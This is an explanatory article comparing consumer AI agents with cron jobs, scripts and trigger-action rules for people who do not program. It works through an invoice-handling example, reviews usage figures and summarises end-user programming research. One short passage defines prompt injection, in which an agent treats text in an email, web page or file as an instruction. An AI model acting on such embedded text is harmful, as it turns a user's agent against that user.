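# Personal AI agents for people who do not program, compared with scripts and cron jobs

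## Scripts, cron jobs and personal agents

A personal agent is a language model (software that produces text in response to text) that uses tools, memory and access to a person's accounts to carry out tasks for them. Examples include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and the open-source program OpenClaw. Users write what they want in ordinary sentences, and the agent searches the mailbox, fills in the form or updates the spreadsheet. Programmers have automated recurring chores like these since the 1970s. They write a script, a short program that carries out a fixed list of steps, and have a scheduler run it at set times. People who could not program had narrower tools, such as spreadsheets, macros and "if this happens, do that" rules. Researchers have studied for decades how those people fared.

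An agent that reads email and fills in a spreadsheet looks like a script that anyone can write. People deciding which tasks to give an agent need to know how similar the two are, and a small task is enough to test this. Ana runs a business whose suppliers email her their invoices. Every weekday at 07:00, she wants her computer to find new invoices in her inbox, save them to a folder, enter the supplier, amount and due date in a spreadsheet, and warn her about any due within three days.

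### The script and the cron job

On Unix and Linux computers the usual scheduler is a program called cron. It runs in the background and checks once a minute whether anything is due. Each user can give it a table, the crontab, whose entries The Open Group's *crontab*, part of the Unix standard, defines as commands together with the times for running them. A cron job is a command that cron runs at such times without anyone present. Ana's takes up one line:

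`0 7 * * 1-5 /home/ana/invoices.sh`

The first five fields of a cron job's line give the time and the rest of the line gives the command (Vixie, 2012, *crontab(5)* manual page).

| Field | Allowed values | Ana's line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0 to 59 | 0 | on the hour |
| Hour | 0 to 23 | 7 | at seven in the morning |
| Day of month | 1 to 31 | * | any date |
| Month | 1 to 12 | * | any month |
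| Day of week | 0 to 7 (0 and 7 both mean Sunday) | 1-5 | Monday to Friday |
| Command | any command | /home/ana/invoices.sh | run the script "invoices.sh" in Ana's home folder |

The notation is compact and easy to get wrong. Swapping the first two numbers would make the job run at seven minutes past midnight. A beginner who wanted the job to run on the first of the month, but only if that was a weekday, might put a 1 in the third field and leave the 1-5 in the fifth. But when a line restricts both day fields, cron runs the command if either one matches, so the job would run every weekday and also on any first of the month that fell on a weekend.

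Nothing in the line concerns invoices. Cron starts the script with Ana's own rights on the computer, and everything else is up to the script. One execution of an automation from start to finish is a run, and in each run the script must do the following:

1. Log in to the mailbox, with a password or with an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account within stated limits without the password.
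2. Fetch the messages that have arrived since the last run, which means keeping a record of the ones it has already handled.
3. Pick out the invoices by a fixed test, for instance a PDF attachment plus the word "invoice" in the subject line.
4. Save each attachment to the folder under a name that does not overwrite an earlier file.
5. Extract the text of each PDF and find the supplier, amount and due date in it, using patterns that fit that supplier's layout.
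6. Add a row to the spreadsheet for each invoice.
7. Compare every due date in the spreadsheet with today's date and send Ana a message listing those within three days.

Most of this is routine for a programmer, but steps 3 and 5 take the most work. An email with "statement of account" in the subject line fails the test in step 3, and if a supplier prints "payable within 30 days" instead of a date, the patterns in step 5 won't match. The script will keep missing both until someone edits it.

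### Earlier tools for people who do not program

Hiring a programmer for every chore like Ana's was never practical. Burnett and Scaffidi, in *End-User Development*, point out that people's software needs are too varied and change too often for professional developers to meet, because developers work too slowly and don't know each user's field. Several kinds of tools were developed to let people do the job themselves.

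The spreadsheet is by far the most successful. A formula in a cell is a small program that recalculates its result whenever the figures it uses change. If an invoice's due date is in cell C2, the formula `=C2-TODAY()<=3` becomes TRUE three days before that date and stays TRUE once the invoice is overdue. A macro is a stored series of commands inside an application, which the user starts with a key or a button. Ana could have one that sorts her sheet and colors the urgent rows, though somebody would still have to type in the invoices. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites a projection that by 2012 more than 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

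Many office programs can record a macro while the user works and then replay it. This is the simplest case of programming by demonstration, in which the user performs a task and the software infers a repeatable program from it. Exact replay is of little use for invoices because each one is different, so the software has to generalize. Suppose Ana opens an invoice and copies 240.00 into her sheet. One demonstration is not enough to determine whether she meant the number at that spot on the page, the number after the word "Total", or the largest number in the document. Researchers have built many prototypes that try to resolve such ambiguities, but few have been widely used.

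Trigger-action rules avoid the guesswork by letting users choose from menus. Each rule has the form "if this happens, do that". In IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", the user picks a trigger in one online service and an action in another. Zapier does the same for office software and allows several actions in a row. In Apple's Shortcuts, the user builds a list of ready-made actions that can start at a time of day or on an event. Ana could take a few minutes to set up a rule that saves the attachment of any email with "invoice" in its subject line. Getting the amount and due date out of the PDF is harder because a plain rule passes the file along without reading it. The three-day warning needs a second rule that runs on a schedule.

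### End-user programming

Formulas, macros and rules are all forms of end-user programming. Ko and colleagues define this as programming done mainly to get a result for personal use, rather than to produce software for others. They reject some researchers' use of the term to mean amateur work. A developer with decades of experience who writes a quick script to tidy some files is doing end-user programming. So is an accountant who tracks a family loan in a spreadsheet at home, but not one who builds a tax spreadsheet that colleagues at the office will share and maintain for years. The boundary is a matter of degree, and a program needs more design and testing the more people and uses it has to serve.

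Their definition of a program is equally broad, covering any collection of specifications that can take varying inputs and that a computing device can execute or interpret. Email rules, heating schedules and the timer settings on a video recorder all qualify. A program must also work on future inputs, so doing a computation once by hand does not count.

That last condition helps separate errands from programs among the things people ask of agents. "Save the invoice that came this morning" is an errand. "Every weekday at 07:00, find new invoices and enter them in my spreadsheet" is a program under this definition, even though it is in English, because it will run on mail that nobody has sent yet. It counts as a specification even if it leaves a lot open, since the definition requires only that a device can interpret it. Much like someone who has just written a formula, Ana has to foresee cases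 that will come up when she is not watching.

*Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) already extends the term in this direction, treating programming by conversation as a type of end-user programming and citing the 2011 definition. Over two months, blind and low-vision participants described camera tools in plain language, and the coding agent GitHub Copilot built them. The participants, two in a first phase and five in a second, made 37 tools in 68 rounds of work, including one for spotting an arriving Uber. All of them were at ease with technology, so the study is weak evidence about complete beginners. An important difference from Ana's case is that Copilot wrote code that then did the work, whereas a personal agent can carry out a standing instruction without such code.

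### How an agent carries out a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside an ordinary program that runs a loop. The model reads the goal and everything that has happened in the run so far, then requests a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool request, or until the program stops it at some limit.

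OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the release notes for an early consumer product of this type, describes it as switching between reasoning and action. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its tools were a browser that the model operates by sight, a terminal for running code, and connectors, which let an agent read from or act in other services, such as email or a calendar.

Ana's agent still needs a scheduler, much like cron, to start it at 07:00. Suppose it is a Tuesday. In the first turn, the model receives Ana's instruction, the date and a description of each tool. It picks the email connector and requests all messages with attachments since Monday morning. The connector returns an invoice from a print shop, an electricity bill with the subject "Your December statement", and a newsletter advertising invoicing software.

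In the second turn, the state includes those three messages. The model classifies the first two as invoices, although only one uses the word "invoice". It then picks a tool that saves their attachments to the folder and returns the text. The print shop's invoice is for $240, due by Thursday, and the electricity company's is for $96, due by the end of the month.

In the third turn, the model picks the spreadsheet tool and supplies two new rows. The tool adds them and returns the whole sheet, which includes an older invoice, entered three weeks ago and due tomorrow. After reading this, the model needs no more tools, so it writes a message warning Ana about the print shop and the older invoice, and the loop ends.

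Nobody had to write a test for invoices or a pattern for each supplier's layout, which were the laborious parts of the script. But the older invoice appeared in the warning partly by luck. If the spreadsheet tool had returned only a confirmation, the model would have needed a fourth turn to read the earlier rows, and nothing in the loop forces it to take one. The script compares every due date on every run because that comparison is written into the file as step 7.

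### Consumer products in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT could already search the web and run code when OpenAI added a scheduler. On January 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users got a test version of scheduled tasks that let them set one-time reminders and recurring actions. On July 17, the company launched ChatGPT agent, which used its own computer and chose among tools to finish a job. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

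OpenClaw came from outside the large companies. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), calls it perhaps the earliest prototype of the personal agent. The developer Peter Steinberger started it in late 2025 under the name Clawd, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic threatened a trademark claim, and then renamed it OpenClaw. It became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, saying he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use.

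In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs whose scheduled tasks could repeat at set times, start on a trigger or watch for changes. Then three products arrived in September, on dates that 爱范儿 lists:

- Meta released Muse on September 8. It runs on a separate computer in the cloud, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises that anyone can use it with "no technical experience required".
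- Manus, a company that makes AI agents, released Cue on September 28. Each Cue agent has its own email address, phone number and digital wallet, so that it need not always act through the user's accounts.
- OpenAI presented Dots on September 29. The user gives a Dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*. Each one has a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

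On the day of the Dots launch, OpenAI also began letting changes in connected apps start automations in ChatGPT. These automations are trigger-action rules with a language model in place of the fixed action.

At first, individuals needed a Pro plan, which started at $100 a month, to use Dots. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

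### The parts of an automation

Ana's crontab line, an IFTTT rule and a Dot have the same parts, so they are easier to compare part by part. The instruction is the script, two menu choices or paragraph of English that the user supplies in advance. The run is what the software does with the instruction, either following fixed steps or deciding what to do as it goes. Access is the set of accounts and files the software can reach during a run, through passwords, access tokens or connectors.

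An agent can pause to ask the user to allow or refuse a proposed action, which is called an approval request. The user can also grant standing permission for a whole class of actions, so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. Cron runs a script without asking for approval, so by saving the line in her crontab, Ana has in effect given standing permission for everything in the script.

A script treats the words in an invoice as data to search for a date and an amount. A language model, however, receives Ana's instruction and the supplier's invoice as the same kind of text. This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. Agents also read material that is meant to instruct them, such as skills, which are shareable add-ons containing instructions, and sometimes code, for a new task.

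Cron jobs and agents also reveal mistakes in different ways. By default, cron emails the crontab's owner anything a job prints, including error messages. Some agents keep an audit trail, a record of what an automation did, and Meta promises one to every Muse user. If a run fails to find an invoice, the omission may not appear in either the email or the audit trail.

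## What people use personal agents for, and how this goes beyond scripting

People give personal agents some tasks that a programmer would have scripted years ago, some that no ordinary script could do, and some that a script would still do better. One request can mix all three. Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, give the example of a Comet user who wants to unsubscribe from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. A script can count the messages from each sender, but deciding which ones are promotional takes judgment, since a shop may send offers and receipts from the same address. Unsubscribing often means finding the right button on a web page, and every company designs that page differently.

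### Chores that a script could always do

Suppose Ana has 400 scanned receipts, named "scan0001.pdf" to "scan0400.pdf", and wants the date of each scan in its file name. A script of a few lines could rename them. She would also like an email every morning with the day's appointments and the weather, which a longer script started by cron could send. Ana can't write either script.

IFTTT met part of this demand. Its rules can also control household devices, for instance by blinking a lamp when an email arrives. By September 2015, more than 100,000 people had publicly shared 224,590 rules, many of them duplicates. Most people seem to have wanted to link online services more than to control devices. According to *An Empirical Characterization of IFTTT*, which uses six months of data, connected devices were 52% of the services on offer but only 16% of use.

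With an agent, the user no longer has to find a suitable trigger and action in a menu. OpenAI reports that its non-technical employees regularly use Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, to automate tasks, convert data and find errors in programs. Unlike Ana, they have training sessions, unlimited use and colleagues who build the software.

### Tasks that need judgment or a website made for people

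A hotel owner might want complaints about dirty rooms to go to the housekeeper and complaints about money to go to the office. A rule that looks for words such as "room" and "clean" would send "The room was spotless, but you charged me twice" to the housekeeper. Adding more words to the rule would correct some mistakes but cause others. A language model can usually sort that message correctly because it uses the whole sentence.

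Websites are another obstacle for scripts. Scripts work best with services that offer an application programming interface, a set of commands meant for other software, but many shops, clinics and local governments have only web pages. Scripts can operate some of these pages. Burnett and Scaffidi describe CoScripter, a tool whose scripts direct a browser step by step, for instance to look up a flight on the American Airlines site. But if the airline moves or renames a field, somebody has to repair the script. An agent looks at the current page and can often still find the field.

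Nobody can script haggling over a bill as a fixed series of steps, because half of the conversation comes from the other side. If Ana's phone company raises her price, an agent can open the support chat, mention a competitor's offer, and then decide whether $5 off is good enough or whether to ask again.

Ana's invoices fall partly into this group. Recognizing and reading them takes judgment, but saving the files and comparing dates does not.

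### Tasks that suit a script or a rule better

A backup should copy every changed file in the same way every night. This requires no judgment, so an agent's flexibility only adds ways to go wrong. If an agent skipped a folder because it looked unimportant, the owner might not find out until the disk failed.

Ordinary software is more reliable than a language model for exact calculations. A spreadsheet formula gives the same total every time for the same figures, but a language model that adds up a column by writing out an answer can make mistakes. A well-designed agent avoids this by running code or putting a formula in the sheet, in which case ordinary software still does the arithmetic.

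Scripts are also cheaper for frequent tasks. Cron can check a folder every minute for almost nothing, while an agent has to use a language model for each check. According to Сизов's (2026) account of Meta's October call with analysts in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Meta expects Muse to need a great deal of computing in the near term and hopes to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient.

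### What Comet users ask for

Yang and colleagues examined desktop use of Comet from its launch on July 9, 2025, to October 22. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, so a plain web search did not qualify. They sorted the requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent.

Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. Productivity, which includes editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task, at 9%, was help with course exercises, followed by summarizing research and by writing or editing documents, little of which a script could do.

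At launch, Comet was open only to people on Perplexity's $200-a-month plan and some from a waiting list. It reached the general public three weeks before the study ended, so the people studied were not typical computer users. The launch group made up 4% of users but made 19% of agent requests. The researchers estimate that software engineers alone were 14% of the people who tried the agent, so many users could have written a script.

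Yang and colleagues left out business customers, logged-out users and anyone who opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. They also dropped the rare requests that triggered more than one action in the browser or another application. That could exclude a task like Ana's, which reads from a mailbox and writes to a spreadsheet. Because they sorted requests by subject and website, their results don't distinguish a one-time task from a standing instruction.

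### How many people use agents

OpenAI's data suggest that few of its individual customers were using agents by mid-2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined people who had used ChatGPT or Codex within a 28-day period. Fewer than 1% of those on free or personal paid plans had used Codex, compared with 17.3% on business plans and close to 100% of OpenAI's own staff. The few individuals who used Codex relied on it heavily, and it produced 16.5% of all the output that individuals got from the two products.

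OpenAI's research summary, *How agents are transforming work*, reports that the number of individual users who are not developers had risen 137-fold since August 2025, from a tiny starting number. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were office workers and other professionals who are not developers.

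The 1% figure still understates total agent use. ChatGPT also has agent features, and 21.9% of its responses used at least one tool, although many may have been simple web searches. The data also end before OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and Dots. The Next Web adds that every statistic comes from OpenAI, which profits from the product it is measuring.

Muse grew much faster, though reports of its success mix up different measures. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21, six weeks after the launch, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. Сизов describes this as 10 million users and treats it as confirming an estimate by the research company Sensor Tower, but Sensor Tower had estimated downloads. Someone can download an app without opening an account, or open an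 account and never come back.

About a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. That would be around 2.5 million people. Some weeks after the launch, Muse had more than 4 million weekly users, of whom more than 3 million typed at least one prompt, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The remaining million or so may include people who only read the results of tasks they had set up earlier, which is the use most like a cron job.

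Shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200, and Сизов lists email and calendar tasks among the other popular uses. Meta has a reason to highlight shopping, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete. Six weeks is also too short to tell how many people will keep using Muse once the novelty wears off.

All these numbers come from American companies. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence about use on Chinese platforms. The figures also do not include OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines.

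### What people say they would delegate

Surveys can reach people beyond a single company's customers, but the answers depend on what respondents think an "agent" is. In June 2026, 8% of 7,675 American adults reported using agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). In a separate survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON, 68% said they used an agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

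SEON's figure is hard to believe. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll in which 65% of American adults had used any language model, including ordinary chatbots, in the past week. Weekly agent use is unlikely to have overtaken that within months, so many of SEON's respondents probably had chatbots in mind.

Rijo's headline number counts everyone who picked at least one task from a list, but no single task drew more than 12%. Booking a restaurant was the most popular, followed by buying groceries at 11% and managing a smart home at 10%. Only 5% would let an agent buy a car. Among respondents, 18% thought agents were a good idea and 41% were unsure. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the report, sells help with how brands appear in AI answers. Its release did not give the number of tasks on the list or define "agent".

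People are more cautious about letting an agent spend money. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, even for a purchase they had asked for. The share was 65% among baby boomers and 34% among millennials. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports that one in ten consumers would trust an agent to complete a transaction without their approval.

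The surveys that found this hesitation cover the general public, whereas Muse's shoppers had already chosen to set up an agent, which may explain why shopping is popular there. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, finds that experience with AI helps predict who is ready to hand over control. Using AI may make people more willing to delegate, or people who are already willing may try AI sooner.

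### Earlier counts of people who program for themselves

The best-known figure for end-user programming is 55 million Americans. In 1995 the software engineering researcher Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have that many end-user programmers by 2005, but *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* concludes that he had really estimated how many people would use computers at work. Ko and colleagues cite a projection for 2012 that coincidentally also came to 55 million, but those were spreadsheet and database users, counted only as potential end-user programmers.

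| People counted | Number | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Computer users at work | 90 million | US, projection for 2012 |
| Users of spreadsheets or databases at work | over 55 million | US, projection for 2012 |
| People who would describe themselves as programmers | over 13 million | US, projection for 2012 |
| Professional programmers | under 3 million | US, projection for 2012 |
| People who had publicly shared an IFTTT rule | over 100,000 | September 2015 |
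| Weekly Codex users | over 5 million | June 2026 |
| People who had set up Muse | over 10 million | US and Canada, October 2026 |
| Weekly Muse users | over 4 million | weeks after the September 2026 launch |

The 55 million and 10 million figures count everyone who has the tool, so the first includes an accountant who only reads a colleague's spreadsheet, and the second includes someone who opened Muse once and forgot about it. The IFTTT figure errs in the other direction, because it counts only people who published a rule they had built.

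Weekly users are a better guide to how many people rely on agents, and by that measure Muse and Codex remain far behind the spreadsheet. Even weekly use includes one-off errands such as ordering groceries. None of the agent figures in the table shows how many people, like Ana, have an instruction that runs repeatedly.

### Time saved and time spent supervising

Perplexity also sells Computer, an agent for longer jobs. Yang estimates in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* that Computer cuts the time for a task by 87% on average, compared with getting answers from Perplexity's search assistant and doing the remaining steps by hand. The estimate is based on 10,000 pairs of sessions from early 2026 in which the same user gave both products a nearly identical request.

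The researchers estimated the speedup without timing those users. They listed the actions the agent had taken, assigned each one the time an experienced person would need, and assumed ten minutes of human supervision. The agent would keep some advantage even if supervision took more than 20 times as long, so it seems to have a real advantage on these tasks. The size of that advantage is much less certain, because accounts from the 25 users the researchers interviewed implied speedups of 5 to 300 times. Yang also acknowledges that early users of Computer were unusually comfortable with AI.

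How much an agent saves depends heavily on how long the task is. By the study's break-even estimate, a person who could do the manual steps in under 20 minutes would match the agent on cost. Ana might need ten minutes a day to enter her invoices by hand. If she spends ten minutes checking the agent's rows against the PDFs, she saves no time. She saves time only if she checks less, for example by checking only the amounts. The study compared an agent with manual work, so it offers no evidence on whether Ana would do better with an agent or a script.

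Another drawback is that Computer stopped at least once to wait for the user in 38% of sessions, usually for approval or to ask a question, compared with 0.8% for the search assistant. A user at the screen can respond in a few seconds, but an automation that pauses at 07:00 may wait until its owner checks on it.

People who supervise several agents at once have complained of mental exhaustion, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). This evidence is anecdotal, and the problem is probably confined to heavy users, since 64% of individual Codex users never had two agents working at the same time in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. Johnston and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which office workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially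 on email, but their mix of tasks hardly changed. The tool was an assistant built into office software, so the result applies only loosely to personal agents.

Measuring time saved also leaves out work that people would otherwise not have attempted. Yang found that 23% of requests to Computer involved a kind of activity the user had never tried with the search assistant, though a language model classified the requests. Beginners may find it harder to use agents for new kinds of work. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to use Manus and Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, for the kinds of tasks that companies advertise. Participants were generally impressed but had serious usability problems, partly because the agents' abilities did not match what they expected.

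For some disabled people, doing a task alone matters more than doing it faster. If a booking form doesn't work with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud), a blind person may have to ask someone else to fill it in, but an agent could do this instead. Some blind and low-vision people built their own camera tools, which is an encouraging precedent, but they were too few to show how much disabled people in general would gain from personal agents.

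## Telling a tool when to act and what to do

Anyone who automates a recurring task has to decide when it runs and what it does. Programmers usually write the two separately, with the time in the crontab and the work in the script. Ana gives an agent both in one sentence. Plain language makes most of the difficulty of setting the schedule, "every weekday at 07:00", go away, but it helps much less with describing the work, and her sentence leaves open what to do with several kinds of invoice.

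### Clocks, events and regular checks

A clock schedule suits Ana because she wants the spreadsheet ready when she sits down to work. The drawback is that an invoice that arrives at 07:05 on a Friday waits until Monday.

An event trigger avoids the wait by starting a run as soon as something happens. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists Gmail, Slack (a workplace chat service) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code) as sources of events. The user describes the event and the action in ordinary words, then reviews the resulting trigger, condition and prompt (the written instruction to the model).

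A Gmail task can start on every new message or only on those with a certain sender or subject. If Ana filters for "invoice" in the subject line, the filter works like the script's keyword test and misses the electricity bill, because the model reads only the messages that pass it. Without a filter, every newsletter starts a run. ChatGPT allows 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks, and it may group several events together.

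Some agents instead wake at regular intervals and decide whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw's developers called this the heartbeat. *Heartbeat migration* explains that they have since turned it into an ordinary scheduled job, and setting up OpenClaw creates one named "Proactive check". The job normally wakes the agent every 30 minutes, once the agent is idle, and the agent stays silent if nothing needs attention. Most of these checks, up to 48 a day, use the language model but find nothing to do. The owner can limit the job to certain hours, rewrite it or delete it.

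Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can set its own interval between checks. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a loop in which the model chooses how long to wait after each check, from one minute to one hour. It waits briefly when work is finishing and longer when nothing is pending, and it gives its reason each time.

Regular checks work well for a vague goal such as "tell me if anything in my inbox can't wait", where no filter could define what counts. They work poorly for invoices, because if the agent reported nothing one morning, Ana couldn't tell whether no bills were urgent or the agent had misjudged one.

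OpenAI seems to have moved toward giving users more say over proactive features. Its Pulse feature prepared briefings without a request, and the company later shifted that work into scheduled tasks. SQ Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying it learned that proactive features are most useful when the user can steer them. ChatGPT can still start some work unasked. For example, connecting a bank account to its finance feature may create a weekly update, which continues until the user pauses or deletes it.

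### Limits, sleeping computers and schedules that stop

Cron puts no practical limit on the number of jobs and can run each one as often as every minute. Agents are more restricted because every run uses the provider's computers.

| Product | Active tasks allowed | Most frequent schedule | Can a new email start a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | 3 | daily | no |
| ChatGPT Plus | 5 | hourly | yes |
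| ChatGPT Pro | 15 | hourly | yes |
| Claude Cowork, paid plans | none stated | hourly | no |
| Gemini Spark, July 2026 | 50 | hourly | yes |

The options for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, come from Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. The figures for Spark, Google's personal agent, come from Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, which also gives a limit of 15 tasks running at once. The Spark figures may be out of date because Google merged Spark into the main Gemini chat in October (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). In November, Google made Tasks in Gemini free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*).

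Start times can also be imprecise. Free ChatGPT users choose a window such as the morning, so Ana would need a paid plan to schedule a task for 07:00. Google describes Spark's times as approximate and warns against using its monitors for anything urgent, such as buying tickets as soon as they go on sale. This matters little for invoices, where an hour's delay is harmless.

A missed run matters more. If Ana's computer is off at 07:00, ordinary cron skips the job and keeps no record of it. (Many Linux systems include anacron, which runs overdue daily jobs later.) Claude Cowork's tasks also needed an awake computer at first, with the app open, as TechRadar noted. They now run on remote computers and start on time even if the user's laptop is closed. A task that works in a folder on the user's own machine still needs that machine to be awake. OpenClaw also depends on the computer it runs on.

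Anthropic says that when the computer wakes, its desktop app checks the past seven days for missed runs of a local task and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. A task set for nine in the morning might therefore run at eleven at night.

Suppose Ana has told her agent to process "invoices that arrived since yesterday", and she closes her laptop for a week. The one catch-up run covers only one day of mail, so the rest of the week's invoices never reach the spreadsheet. The same wording fails on a computer that is always on if the task runs only on weekday mornings, because each Monday's run looks back one day and misses the mail from Friday morning to Sunday morning. "Since the last completed run" avoids both problems if the agent records the time of each completed run.

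Someone tidying up old conversations could easily switch off an automation. Deleting the chat in which a ChatGPT task began pauses the task, and deleting a task's thread in Spark deleted its schedules too, whereas a line in a crontab stays there until somebody edits it. A Spark schedule also did not run if the user had already reached the plan's usage limit.

### A wrong schedule that runs without an error

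Suppose someone wants a cron job every weekday at nine and types this schedule:

`0 9 * 1 5`

In `0 9 * 1 5`, the 1 and the 5 are meant to stand for Monday to Friday. But cron reads the fourth field as the month and the fifth as the day of the week, so the job runs at nine on Fridays in January. The correct version is `0 9 * * 1-5`. In 2027, the faulty line would run the job 5 times instead of 261.

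Cron accepts the line because its five fields are valid. Cron's emails to the owner don't help, because they cover only jobs that run, and this one rarely does. If the person enters the line in February, nothing happens until the following January, and they will most likely discover the mistake by noticing that results are missing.

An agent makes this error less likely. The user says "every weekday at nine", and the software fills in the fields and shows the schedule in words. When cron can't cleanly express the requested interval, Claude Code rounds it to one that works and reports which one it picked. For example, "every 7 minutes" is usually written `*/7`, which starts over at each full hour and so leaves only four minutes between the run at minute 56 and the next one.

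### Events and states

A rule can depend on an event, which happens at a moment ("it starts raining"), or on a state, which lasts ("it is raining"). People switch between the two without noticing, but software has to treat them differently. A rule that sends a message when rain starts sends one message. A rule that checks every ten minutes and sends a message if it is raining could send dozens in an afternoon.

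Combining conditions makes this harder. "If it starts raining and I come home, turn on the hall light" contains two events, which would have to happen at the same instant. The person probably wants the light to turn on when they come home if it is raining at the time, which is one event and one state.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, pointed out this difference and a similar one among actions. Sending an email is over at once, brewing coffee takes a while and then ends, and a light that comes on stays on until something turns it off. A rule for the last kind of action can easily seem complete when it isn't, since "if it is raining, turn on the hall light" has no instruction for turning it off. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a behavior they wanted.

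In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) tested how well people read rules rather than write them. They identified ten classes of bugs, which involved timing, the order of steps or users' wrong expectations. They then showed 153 people online a set of prewritten rules, half of which had a bug, and asked them to predict what each rule would do. Each participant saw rules that handled time in only one way, depending on how the rules used events and states. For most of the ten classes, people predicted a rule's behavior less accurately when it contained the bug.

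The participants did not live with the rules, so they could not learn from mistakes such as a light staying on all night, and the study may overstate how long such mistakes last. But they were worst at reading the rules that needed correction. This is a problem for ChatGPT and Claude, which both show users a proposed task before scheduling it, on the assumption that a person who reads it will notice what is wrong.

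Better wording may not stop people from confusing events with states. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, asked 85 non-programmers which words they preferred for each, and tested which words helped them tell the two apart. Participants tended to choose "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people recognize an event. Instructions given to an agent in English have the same ambiguity.

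People can instead state the result they want and let software write the rules. In AutoTap, a research system from 2019, a novice states a property that should always hold, such as that the window is never open while it rains. The software translates the property into formal logic and generates rules that satisfy it. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. Agents accept the same kind of request, but a language model does not guarantee that the property will hold, as a logical derivation does.

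Ana's own request has the same problem. "Warn me about any invoice due within three days" describes a state, so she is warned about an invoice due on Thursday every day from Monday to Thursday. If that annoys her, she might ask for a single warning "three days before the due date", which describes an event. For invoices due on a Tuesday or Wednesday, that event falls on a weekend, when nothing runs, so a tool that took her request literally would never warn her about them.

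### The learning barriers that plain language removes

Timing is only part of what makes programming hard for beginners. In *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, Ko, Myers and Aung (2004) studied beginners learning the programming language Visual Basic .NET and sorted the barriers these beginners met into six categories, which fit Ana's task well.

| Barrier | What the learner can't do | Ana's version | With an agent |
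|---|---|---|---|
| Design | decide what the program should do | What should happen to a refund? | remains |
| Selection | find the right component | Which tool reads a PDF? | mostly gone |
| Coordination | make components work together | How does the amount get from the PDF to the sheet? | mostly gone |
| Use | operate a component correctly | What search pattern finds a due date? | mostly gone |
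| Understanding | explain unexpected behavior | Why is there no row for the electricity bill? | remains |
| Information | check that explanation | Did the run ever open that email? | remains |

Selection, coordination and use all concern the steps between an idea and a working program. A language model handles most of these steps, so someone who has never heard of a search pattern can now get a due date out of a PDF.

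Ana still has a selection problem, in a different form. She has to know what the agent can and can't do, even though she doesn't have to choose a PDF reader. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study sometimes misjudged what an agent could do.

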